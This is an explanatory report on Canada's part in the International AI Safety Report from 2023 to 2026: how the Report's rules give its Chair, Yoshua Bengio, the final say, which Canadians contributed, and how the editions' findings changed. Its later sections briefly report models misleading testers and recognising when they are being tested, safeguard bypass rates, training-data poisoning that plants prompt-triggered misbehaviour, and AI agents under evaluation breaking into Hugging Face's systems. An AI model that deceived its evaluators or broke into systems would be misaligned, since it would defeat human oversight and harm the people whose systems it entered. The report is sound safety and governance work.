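# Canada's role in the International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

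## How the Report was commissioned and who decides what

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of the science on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can manage those risks. It covers general-purpose AI, which means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing, coding and making images. The British government commissioned it at a summit in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short Key Updates between the full editions.

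Canada contributes to the Report mainly through individuals and one institute. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. Mila, the Montréal AI research institute he founded, has supplied staff and writers. The Canadian government's formal role is one seat on an advisory panel, the same as Chile's or Rwanda's. Mona Nemer, the Chief Science Advisor of Canada, held Canada's seat for the 2024 and 2025 publications.

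### What the countries agreed at Bletchley Park

The idea came from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. A week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that countries lacked the shared understanding of AI's risks that they needed to address them together. He added that they would have to update this understanding regularly because AI was developing so quickly. He proposed that the countries attending the summit nominate a global panel of experts to publish a "State of AI Science" report, and said the proposal was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments.

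Two texts came out of the summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) committed 28 countries, including Canada, and the European Union to building a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and sustaining it as capabilities grew, but it does not mention a report. The mandate is in a shorter statement that the UK government issued the next day as chair of the summit, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). According to that statement, the countries agreed "to support the development" of an independent review of frontier AI, the term then used for the most capable models. The reviewers would summarise existing research, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and publish before the next summit. Neither text gives the countries a right to approve what the scientists write.

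According to the same statement, the UK, as host, had commissioned Bengio to chair the review. British accounts of the choice differ slightly. In a press release of 2 November, the UK government (2023) reported that countries had agreed on Bengio, whereas ministers told the UK Parliament that the countries had welcomed the initiative and that the UK had commissioned him. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, Bengio says the UK government appointed him. That fits the commissioning statement, which mentions Canada only in the list of countries represented. Canada's innovation minister nevertheless cited the appointment that day as an example of Canadian leadership.

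Bengio was born in Paris. With Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and others, he laid the foundations of deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. He has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. By 2023 he was also warning publicly that AI could pose catastrophic risks, but Yann LeCun, whom the press calls a father of the field along with Bengio and Hinton, disputed this view, as Hemmadi (2023) reported from the summit in *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI*.

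The commissioning statement cites Bengio's Turing Award and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board as credentials. It probably helped that British officials already knew his work firsthand, because he had sat on the expert review panel for the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper for the summit. He already had a known position in an ongoing scientific dispute, so it mattered a good deal how much power the job gave him.

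### The rules of February 2024

On 1 February 2024, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, visited Bengio at Mila. Their joint announcement, the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, listed 32 advisers and replaced the working title "State of the Science" with International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The UK government published the rules for the report the same day in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of 33 short paragraphs.

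It sets up four roles. The Chair has ultimate responsibility for the Report and the final say on its scope, its writers and its content, down to the wording. The writing group consists of the independent researchers who draft it. The Expert Advisory Panel consists of people whom governments and international organisations nominate, one each, to comment on drafts and advise the Chair. The Secretariat is the staff who run the process. Work then proceeds in this order:

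1. The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The Secretariat handles the recruiting and may advise on who should write, but the Chair decides.
2. The Panel meets at least twice while the work is under way, with the Chair presiding, and its members give feedback on drafts.
3. The Secretariat collates the members' comments and coordinates the edits that follow.
4. If members disagree over the content, the Chair and the Secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair settles the matter.
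5. The Panel receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Two of the document's general principles limit how the Chair can use this authority. The Report must show where and why experts disagree, and present the debate objectively. It must also stay neutral on policy. It can describe how well a method of testing AI models works, for example, but it cannot advise governments to make the test compulsory. This neutrality presumably made it easier for governments with very different plans for regulation to join.

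The UK wrote these rules only for the first report (the interim version and the full edition after it) and called for a review of them before any further report. In July 2025, while the second report was being prepared, the UK government's web page introducing the Panel and the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still presented the same document as in force. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same arrangement in firmer words, with the Panel giving "technical feedback only" and the writers taking up reviewers' comments "where appropriate".

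### A Canadian objection, followed through

To see how the rules work, suppose a draft includes the claim that voluntary commitments by AI companies have done little to reduce risk. Canada's nominee objects because they think the evidence is too weak for such a definite statement.

The Secretariat passes the objection to the writers along with everyone else's. If the writers agree, they may soften the sentence or add the studies that point the other way, which settles the matter. If they think their evidence holds and another country's nominee wants the sentence kept, the Chair and the Secretariat look for wording that both nominees can accept, such as a statement that the evidence is mixed. If they find none, Bengio, as Chair, decides whether to keep, change or cut the sentence. If he keeps it, the nominee who objected reads it again in the near-final version and can either drop the objection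 or ask for a note of disagreement, which is added to the Report without changing the sentence.

The nominee would be in a stronger position if the draft urged governments to replace voluntary commitments with law, because the nominee could then cite the rule against policy recommendations. Even then, the Chair would be the one to apply the rule.

The Canadian government cannot block a sentence in the Report at any stage. The rules provide for no vote and no appeal beyond the Chair, who also presides over the Panel's meetings. Ministers could send a different nominee, withdraw from the Panel or criticise the Report in public, but the Chair's text would still be published. The Chair lives in Montréal, but he holds his authority personally and does not share it with the Canadian government. The United States had a nominee on the Panel for the 2024 and 2025 publications. It declined to back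 the 2026 edition and is not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues list, but its withdrawal did not stop publication.

At least one nominee has used the right to record a dissent. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a page of differing views at the back, and both entries came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would take less notice of the Report as a result. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The other 31 nominees, including Canada's, recorded nothing. The tables of contents of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such page. The Panel may have agreed more, or members may just not have thought a note worth the trouble. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because the rules do not require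 anyone to publish the Panel's comments.

### How the climate panel does it

Sunak again drew the comparison with climate science when he closed the summit. He told delegates that the Report was inspired by the way governments had set up the IPCC to reach an international scientific consensus (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). Like the IPCC, the Report uses nominated experts and reviews existing research, but the two differ greatly in who controls the text.

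Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments first decide whether to have a report and agree its scope, outline and budget. Scientists then write it. Experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. Governments comment in writing once more on the summary for policymakers, which is the most widely circulated part. Their delegates then meet and go through the summary line by line until they agree on it. Governments "accept" the underlying chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating each line.

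The Report and the IPCC have similar rules on dissent. The IPCC's Principle 10 asks delegates to use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If they fail, they explain their differing views and can have them recorded, so a single government has no written veto at the IPCC either. But each government can take part in the meeting where delegates settle the wording, and nobody there can settle a disagreement alone, as Bengio can for the Report.

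Governments make use of this. In *The Politics of Approval*, a study of these sessions, Hughes (2024) writes that the scientists present can refuse changes the underlying chapters do not support, but that sentences sometimes still become vaguer or disappear. In 2023 delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary that closed the IPCC's sixth assessment. EcoWatch, drawing on the only media outlet permitted to observe, reported in *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the summary's message.

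Line-by-line approval commits governments to the climate panel's findings. The IPCC's fact sheet (2024) treats government endorsement as a foundation of a report's authority, and governments find it awkward to dispute findings their own delegates have agreed to. Hughes traces how IPCC findings have shaped what countries bargain over in the UN climate negotiations. She also points out that the approval sessions let developing countries contest the framing of the summaries, a benefit that complaints about watering down tend to miss. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the scientists who drafted those summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments. The AI Report has a similar imbalance but no approval session. Nearly all of the 2026 edition's writers work at institutions in Europe and North America, while the nominees of Kenya and Indonesia may only comment.

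The AI Report can be produced faster than an IPCC report. The IPCC's normal minimum periods for its three rounds of review add up to 22 weeks, not counting drafting or the approval session. Bengio's team produced the entire interim version of the AI Report in about six months. It can also include a finding that every government on the Panel dislikes.

The governments that support the Report are not committed to its conclusions. Each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views (the first two put it more flatly), so a minister who finds a conclusion inconvenient has never agreed to it. The Report is also harder for outsiders to check than the IPCC's work. The IPCC publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, but the 2024 rules do not require the Chair to do the same. The Report's faster process is probably right for a technology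 that changes within months, but it relies heavily on the judgement of one person, the Chair. Publishing the reviewers' comments would have been an easy way to let others examine that judgement.

### What was British

The UK commissioned the Report and owns it. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology engaged Bengio. The 2024 rules reserve Crown copyright in the first report, and the two full editions carry the words "Crown owned". Canada also has Crown copyright, but the Crown here is the United Kingdom's. An open licence lets anyone reuse the text, and readers' enquiries go to an address at the British department.

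The original Secretariat was also British, which gave the UK a role that no other government had. Civil servants at its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, coordinated the edits after each round of Panel comments. They could also advise the Chair on whom to appoint and on how to make the text suitable for policymakers. They had no power to decide these matters, but their role was much larger than that of a nominee who attends two meetings. Bengio seems to have seen the difficulty. In his forewords to the interim version and the first full edition (Bengio, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report*), he thanked the UK for its operational support and added that it had been important to him that the government agreed to the writers' "complete independence". That independence rests on the government's word and on the Chair's authority over the text, since nearly all the staff who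 handle the drafts work for the government that commissioned them. The credits of the interim version already list one person from Mila in the Secretariat, beside the British officials.

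## The posts held by Canadians and Canadian institutions

### The Chair

Bengio holds the most powerful post of any Canadian in the Report, but the British government appointed him, and he does not represent Canada. His original commission covered only the first report. When the full edition came out in January 2025, the UK government (2025) announced that he would stay on as Chair for that year. It had also agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home for it.

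Most of his other jobs are in Montréal. In November 2023 Mila introduced him as its scientific director and a professor at the Université de Montréal. He is still a professor there, but by February 2026 he had become an adviser to Mila and the scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit for AI safety research that he founded in June 2025. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as a co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and the Government of Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists him as chair of the group of that name, which advises the federal government.

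These posts make it harder to see him as neutral. Since 2023 he has argued publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. A review he runs could lean towards that view even if every sentence were accurate, because someone has to choose the topics, studies and emphasis. Ireland's nominee made a complaint of this kind about the interim version's negative tone.

Bengio also has an institutional interest in the Report as the founder of LawZero. A safety organisation stands to gain when governments take AI risks seriously, and the Report reviews technical safeguards, which is LawZero's field. LawZero is a non-profit, so Bengio holds no shares in it, but founders also care about their organisation's funding and reputation.

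The rules that the UK government published in 2024 require the Report to be neutral and transparent about contributors' interests. In practice, transparency has meant printing an affiliation beside each name. LawZero has appeared beside Bengio's name since the first Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*), which was published four months after he founded the organisation. Neither full edition lists a declaration of interests in its table of contents, and the credits omit Bengio's advisory role in Ottawa. The Report could easily have included a page on each senior contributor's funding and other posts.

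Each edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the Chair or of governments. This is odd in a document whose wording the Chair controls, and it does little to reassure a sceptic.

Bengio's choice of colleagues is better evidence that he wanted a balanced text. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, a well-known critic of claims that AI threatens human survival, has been a senior adviser to every edition. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote much of that criticism, helped write both full editions. On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears, joined the senior advisers for the January 2025 edition. LeCun is not credited in any edition.

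The report is fairly cautious on the subjects where Bengio, its Chair, is most outspoken, and his own opinion would be hard to guess from what it says about them. In the interim version, Bengio and his writers listed society losing control of AI as a risk that could emerge, but immediately added that researchers debate how likely it is. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that some models had misled the people testing them, but cautioned that the evidence came mostly from laboratories.

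Bengio went further on one occasion, in a signed "Chair's note" that made clear to readers the judgement was his own. He added it because OpenAI announced strong test results for a model called o3 after the writers had finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. He wrote that o3 had passed a reasoning test that he and many other experts had thought out of reach. He took the results as a sign that progress might stay fast or speed up, but noted that nobody outside the company yet knew how well the model did on practical work.

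A critic might worry more about the choice of scope than about the wording, because a note of dissent can only balance what the report already covers.

Such a critic could point to the 2026 edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) confined to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which brought the Report closer to the dangers that Bengio stresses. In his foreword, he explains that he narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, to complement other efforts, including the UN panel's. His explanation may well be right, but the rules give him the final say on scope. Eighteen months earlier, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues had described the Report's design as narrow, with a limited set of stakeholders, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*.

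It would have been hard to find a Chair of Bengio's scientific standing with no known position on AI risk. Appointing LeCun would have raised the same worry, because his views are opposed to Bengio's.

### Mila's staff in the Secretariat

Under the original plan, the UK was to set up the Secretariat alone, and Mila had no part in it. But the interim version of May 2024 credited Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila alongside an unnamed group of British officials. The January 2025 edition lists two people from Mila and eight from the British institute. The October 2025 update and later publications list five from Mila: Prud'homme, Jonathan Barry, Marc-Antoine Guérard, Claire Latendresse and Cassidy MacNeil. They are five of the 14 people listed in the 2026 edition.

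The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's press release for that edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), instead placed the Secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute and mentioned Mila only in Bengio's job title. The two accounts are compatible if Britain hosts the Secretariat and Mila lends it staff. The release went out from Montréal and the credits do not list the "Office of the Chair" separately, so the Mila staff may also be that office.

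The Secretariat works closely on the text, but the credits do not show which tasks Mila's staff do in Montréal and which are done in London. Mila is a research institute, and its staff do not act for the Canadian government. As their number grows, the Report depends less on British civil servants and more on the institute that its Chair founded.

Neither the press release nor the credits of any edition or update list a funder for Mila's part. Mila receives public money from the federal and Quebec governments, so Canadian taxpayers may have covered some of the cost, but Britain may equally have paid for it as part of running the Report. Without published figures, nobody can credit Canada with a financial contribution through Mila.

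### Canada's seat on the Panel

Nemer holds the only post that the Canadian government fills. She is a medical researcher and has been Chief Science Advisor since 2017. She was still Canada's nominee in the UK government's July 2025 list of Panel members.

Nemer almost certainly kept her seat on the Panel for the 2026 edition. The edition lists only the Panel's countries, and its members are named on the Report's website. Bengio and colleagues also included the members, without their roles, among the 92 authors listed on the preprint they posted on 24 February 2026. The edition credits 60 of those people as Chair, writers or advisers. The other 32, including Nemer, match the Panel's 29 countries and three international organisations.

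She also remained Chief Science Advisor. In 2024 the Prime Minister reappointed her for three years from 25 September. She appeared before MPs in that role in June 2026, and the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *SMP 2026 Delegates Selected* still gave her that title in September.

The government nominated her, but her office exists to give it independent advice. At the June hearing, she told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that her role was to provide "independent, unbiased scientific information", not to defend or criticise government decisions (*Evidence*, 2026). Her comments on the drafts were therefore probably her own scientific judgement and not an agreed government position. By contrast, both American nominees came from the Department of Commerce, and Japan sent a Sony executive.

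According to the British list, Panel members also "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. Nemer has done little of this in the speeches and testimony best suited to it. In October 2025 she spoke on trustworthy AI to science ministers in Kyoto. In *Science, Technology and Innovation for Future Society* (Nemer, 2025), she called for transparent evaluation methods and quick ways to share lessons across borders, which is close to the Report's purpose. She praised the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body launched in 2024, but did not mention the Report or her seat on its Panel.

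Her opening statement to the MPs in June 2026 covered fusion energy, natural capital, data governance and Arctic research, but again did not mention the Report. When an MP asked about her part in the federal AI strategy, she talked about her conversations with the minister and a paper by her youth council. She may have pressed the Report's findings on ministers in private. Her comments on the drafts are not public either, so we cannot tell whether she changed anything in the text.

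### The American withdrawal

The United States is the only country to have left the Panel. The British list of July 2025 still included an American member, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, who had replaced Saif Khan. Both Key Updates that autumn gave the number of countries as 30 (the second, from November, is Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*). By February 2026 it was 29.

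When the report was published, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He did not treat this as fatal, but said that the wider the consensus, the better. The American government has given no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's questions. The government may have disliked the content. The withdrawal also fits a broader pattern, as the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

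American researchers stayed involved in the report. Nine of the 2026 edition's 33 writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed drafts. A government that gives up its seat loses one adviser and any standing that comes from being on the list of countries. The same would be true for Canada, because its other contributors' places do not depend on the Canadian government.

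### Writers, advisers and reviewers

The Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, who take part as individuals. The table counts everyone credited with a Canadian affiliation, whatever their nationality, and includes the interim version for comparison.

| Post | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Panel member | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scientific lead, or adviser to the Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
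| Writers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Senior advisers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Secretariat staff | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **All people** | **5** | **7** | **11** |
| Companies reviewing drafts | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the increase comes from Mila's Secretariat staff. Without them, Canadian institutions account for five of the 96 experts in the January 2025 edition and six of the 92 authors in 2026.

The most senior of them after Bengio was Sören Mindermann of Mila, the scientific lead of the interim version and the first full edition. He and the British department were the contacts for questions about the full edition's content. For the 2026 edition, he was scientific adviser to the Chair during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then a consultant. Whether to include him in the count is a little uncertain, because both Key Updates describe him as independent while the 2026 edition again lists him at Mila.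 That edition's two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, have no Canadian affiliation. Canadian institutions thus had more people in the 2026 edition but a smaller role in directing the writing.

Danielle Goldfarb of Mila was a writer for the interim version and the January 2025 edition. In 2026 Shalaleh Rismani, also of Mila, was one of four "core writers", a rank below the lead writers and chapter leads. She also worked on both Key Updates. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto was in the wider writing group. Hinton, the only senior adviser in the table, is at the same university. Bengio drew three of these contributors from his own institute, but no more than two served at a time, in teams of about 17 to 35 people.

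Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models, is the only Canadian company among the reviewers. It commented on both full editions, alongside 13 other companies in the first and 17 in the second. Like most of the other companies, it has a commercial interest in how governments see the risks of language models.

The 2026 edition also acknowledges many informal reviewers without giving their affiliations. At least three of them, Jackie Cheung, AJung Moon and Siva Reddy, are professors at McGill University in Montréal, so the table somewhat understates the Canadian share of the work.

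Canadian civil society is nearly absent from the report. Neither full edition appears to list a Canadian organisation among its civil society reviewers, although the 2026 edition has about 30. Australia, with a smaller population, had several such reviewers. The Australian government's web page on the 2026 edition names the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New and Good Ancestors Policy among the country's contributors.

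## What the editions said and how they changed, May 2024 to February 2026

AI improved so much in the 21 months between the interim version and the second full edition that some early findings were obsolete by the end. Bengio dealt with this partly by publishing more often and partly by covering less in the 2026 edition.

### The interim version, May 2024

Bengio's team wrote the interim version for the AI summit in Seoul, to give governments a first shared account of what researchers knew about general-purpose AI. Seventy-five experts contributed, including the Panel. The team attributed most of the recent progress to scale. Each year, developers trained leading models with about four times as much computing power and 2.5 times as much data as the year before. Better algorithms also let them get 1.5 to 3 times as much out of the same computing power.

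The report was fairly reassuring about the AI systems of the time. The few studies available gave no clear evidence that AI made dangerous pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. The report also found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. It described scams, fake pornography of real people and bias as much better documented.

The experts disagreed most about how fast AI would progress. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. Much of this disagreement was about whether developers could fix problems such as factual errors with more computing power and refinements of existing techniques, or would need new breakthroughs. Researchers also disagreed about fairness. Some cited mathematical results suggesting that no system can meet every definition of fairness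 at once, and others replied that developers can often reduce bias in practice with little loss of accuracy.

In a note at the back, Bengio admitted that, because of the short schedule, the report omitted many important issues or covered them only briefly. He wanted the next edition to include more about AI's environmental effects and the gap between countries with and without access to AI. He had also kept companies away from the drafts to avoid conflicts of interest, but now invited them to submit evidence.

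### The first full edition, 29 January 2025

The next edition, prepared for the Paris summit in February 2025, followed most of this plan. It had 96 contributing experts, companies reviewed the drafts, and the section on the environment grew from a page or two to about eleven. Bengio and his writers reported that new models did markedly better than those of May 2024 on tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and that many companies were now investing in AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. The contributors still disagreed about where the technology was heading and how much it would change.

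Bengio's signed note on OpenAI's o3, added after the text was final, helps to explain much of what happened in the following year. OpenAI had improved o3's answers by letting it use more computing power on each problem, a technique known as inference scaling. This makes a model more expensive to run, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, which showed that researchers were bringing the cost down. Developers could therefore improve models through inference scaling as well as by training them on more data with more computing power.

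Bengio asked readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote all of the edition's risk assessments. The caveat was honest, but it left readers to work out which assessments had changed and by how much.

### The Key Updates, October and November 2025

Publishing updates between editions was a more lasting remedy. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explained that a yearly report could not keep up with a field that changes within months, sometimes weeks. Eighteen writers produced the update, which came out on 15 October and covered AI capabilities and the risks those capabilities affected most.

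Its most useful figure is the "50% time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a person would need. On a set of software and reasoning tasks, the best result had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The best models also solved over 60% of the problems in a well-known collection of real software faults, up from about 40% in late 2024. Yet overall figures for jobs and wages had hardly changed.

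Researchers disagreed about whether the new models were really reasoning. In one study, models failed on problems above a certain level of complexity even when they had enough computing power. In another, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. Both results suggest that the models rely at least partly on matching patterns they have seen before. That matters more for unfamiliar problems than for routine tasks.

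The second update, published on 25 November, covered safeguards and had 13 writers. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than double the number at the start of the year. They also reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a leading model's safeguards about half the time, and that an attacker could make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts by slipping as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data.

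Developers were responding by layering imperfect safeguards, so that one might catch what another missed. Nobody knew how well this worked in practice, because models and attack methods were changing too fast for researchers to collect systematic evidence.

The updates went through a lighter review than the full editions. The January 2025 edition lists 33 companies and civil society organisations as reviewers. Neither update lists any, although the Panel commented on both. The lighter review was probably sensible for short texts on a few fast-moving subjects.

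### The second full edition, 3 February 2026

Bengio and colleagues prepared the 2026 edition for the AI summit in India that February, with contributions from over 100 experts. They used evidence published before December 2025. To make the edition more useful for planning, they added four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

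The International AI Safety Report 2026 reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, although adoption probably remained below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The October update gave a higher figure of two hours because it was for tasks that agents complete only half the time.

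Several of the interim version's findings had changed considerably by then:

| Subject | May 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices, and added safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI; in one competition an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software |
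| Jobs | Many economists expect new jobs to offset losses, possibly completely | No effect on overall employment, but signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities | Still true, but models are improving in relevant areas and more often recognise when someone is testing them |

The last row also affects how far readers can trust the other rows, because if a model can distinguish a test from real use, testers may miss a dangerous capability before its release.

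Economists still disagreed about whether AI would reduce employment in the long run, and the February 2026 edition reached no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. It described a plateau, steady improvement and dramatic acceleration in AI progress as all plausible by 2030. The range of opinion had been similar in May 2024. Nearly two years of research had shown a lot about what AI could do but had barely narrowed the forecasts of how fast it would improve.

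### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 edition to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. A government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

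For example, a government that imposed strict safeguards against the use of AI to make biological weapons in May 2024 would have acted without strong evidence of a risk, and might have written into law methods that soon became obsolete. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out the danger, though they still had no proof of it. A government waiting for proof would have been relying on the companies' caution.

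The dilemma is much less severe for policies that are easy to reverse or that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to report incidents, so governments can start with these. The 2026 report describes incident reporting as a way to gather evidence, but its rule on policy neutrality prevents it from recommending that governments make reporting mandatory.

Bengio has been more direct when speaking for himself. In an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to act. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which he co-chairs, also puts more weight on the danger of delay. In the summary of its *Preliminary Report*, the panel warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, and does not mention the danger of acting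 too early.

### The narrower scope of 2026

In the January 2025 edition, bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright took up about 29 of the 96 pages on risks. The 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on "emerging risks". It also dropped the separate sections on market concentration and on the gap in AI research between countries, and added one on human autonomy, which covers reliance on AI and on companion chatbots. Dropping the market concentration section was a little surprising, because Bengio told Transformer that the use of AI to create or preserve monopolies deserved more attention.

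Pouget and colleagues, at least one of whom had helped write the interim version, argued for a narrow report in August 2024, after a workshop of experts. They said that advanced AI is already hard to follow, and that a broad scope slows the work and gives countries more to argue about. They proposed an annual report by independent scientists on advanced AI and a separate, broader UN report. Bengio and colleagues add that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, so a careful review is especially valuable there.

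Pouget and colleagues also saw the main political drawback, which is that many governments worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its most advanced risks, and may ignore a report that seems to put other countries' priorities first. The narrowing also went against a 2024 request from Ireland's nominee for more on fundamental rights and AI's effects on society.

The phrase "emerging risks" does not explain the selection very well, either. The 2026 report kept scams and fake intimate images, which it calls well documented, but dropped bias, which the interim report had called both well evidenced and unsolved. A definition of "emerging" loose enough to include scams and fake intimate images could also have included bias.

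Bengio justified the narrower scope partly by saying that the UN Scientific Panel would cover broader concerns. But the panel's members only began their terms on 12 February 2026, nine days after the edition came out, and it published nothing substantial until July. Its July report covers seven broad domains, including human rights and the environment, so the division of labour is now much easier to defend. None of the domains is specifically about bias, privacy or copyright, so a government interested in those may still want to consult the January 2025 edition.

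### What has changed since February 2026

The half-hour figure for coding is now well out of date. By December 2026 the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone citing the 2026 edition on what AI can do should add that its evidence stops in late 2025.

Later events have also challenged the finding on loss of control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long feared a combination of three things: an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, enough ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings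 that let it do so. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

The panel acknowledged that the more mundane, default explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

Whether the incident contradicts the 2026 edition depends on how "loss of control" is defined. Bengio and colleagues reserved the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. People stopped the agents, so the incident does not qualify. The UN panel's broader definition covers any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That people stopped the agents once does not show that they could do so reliably, so the February finding is less reassuring than it was.

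The panel published its brief on 21 September, soon after the incident. An annual report could not have come out so quickly, and the Report's two Key Updates date from 2025.

### The search for a permanent home

In January 2025, the UK government promised to keep providing the Secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home, but it set no deadline. It has since moved the Report from its own website to a separate one, where it plans to publish future reports. The move suggests that the government expects the series to continue, but does not show who will run it.

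In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues assessed three possible hosts: the international network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations. They stressed that their ratings were only a first indication.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
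|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network would have kept the work close to people who test advanced models, but most countries have no such institute. The OECD has long produced annual technical reports, but many countries see it as a club of rich nations, and China could hardly join as an equal partner. The Science Council is less politically contentious but usually gets its funding project by project. The network's "strong" rating for political resistance now looks optimistic, since the United States, one of its leading members, has declined to back the Report.

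Pouget and colleagues advised against handing the International AI Safety Report over to the UN. They wanted the UN to involve governments closely in a slower, broader assessment, as the IPCC does. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the material on risk without gaining much political legitimacy.

The UN chose a model closer to the one they had warned against. The General Assembly appointed 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and their findings need no UN approval. Bengio co-chairs the group with the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The UN lists him under Canada, but he does not represent the Canadian government in the group or in the Report.

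The UN scientific panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, a few days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report had made a similar point in drier language. According to Mila, the co-chairs see the UN report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries with no advanced AI developers.

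The two series now overlap a good deal. Both review evidence on the risks of advanced AI without prescribing policy, and Bengio has led both. The UN panel has a wider mandate, an established secretariat and members whose terms run until February 2029. Its next annual report is due for a conference in New York in May 2027. The AI Report goes deeper into technical questions and has staff at a government institute that tests models, but it depends on Britain continuing to pay for them. There is still a good case for keeping a separate technical report if someone agrees to fund it for several years.

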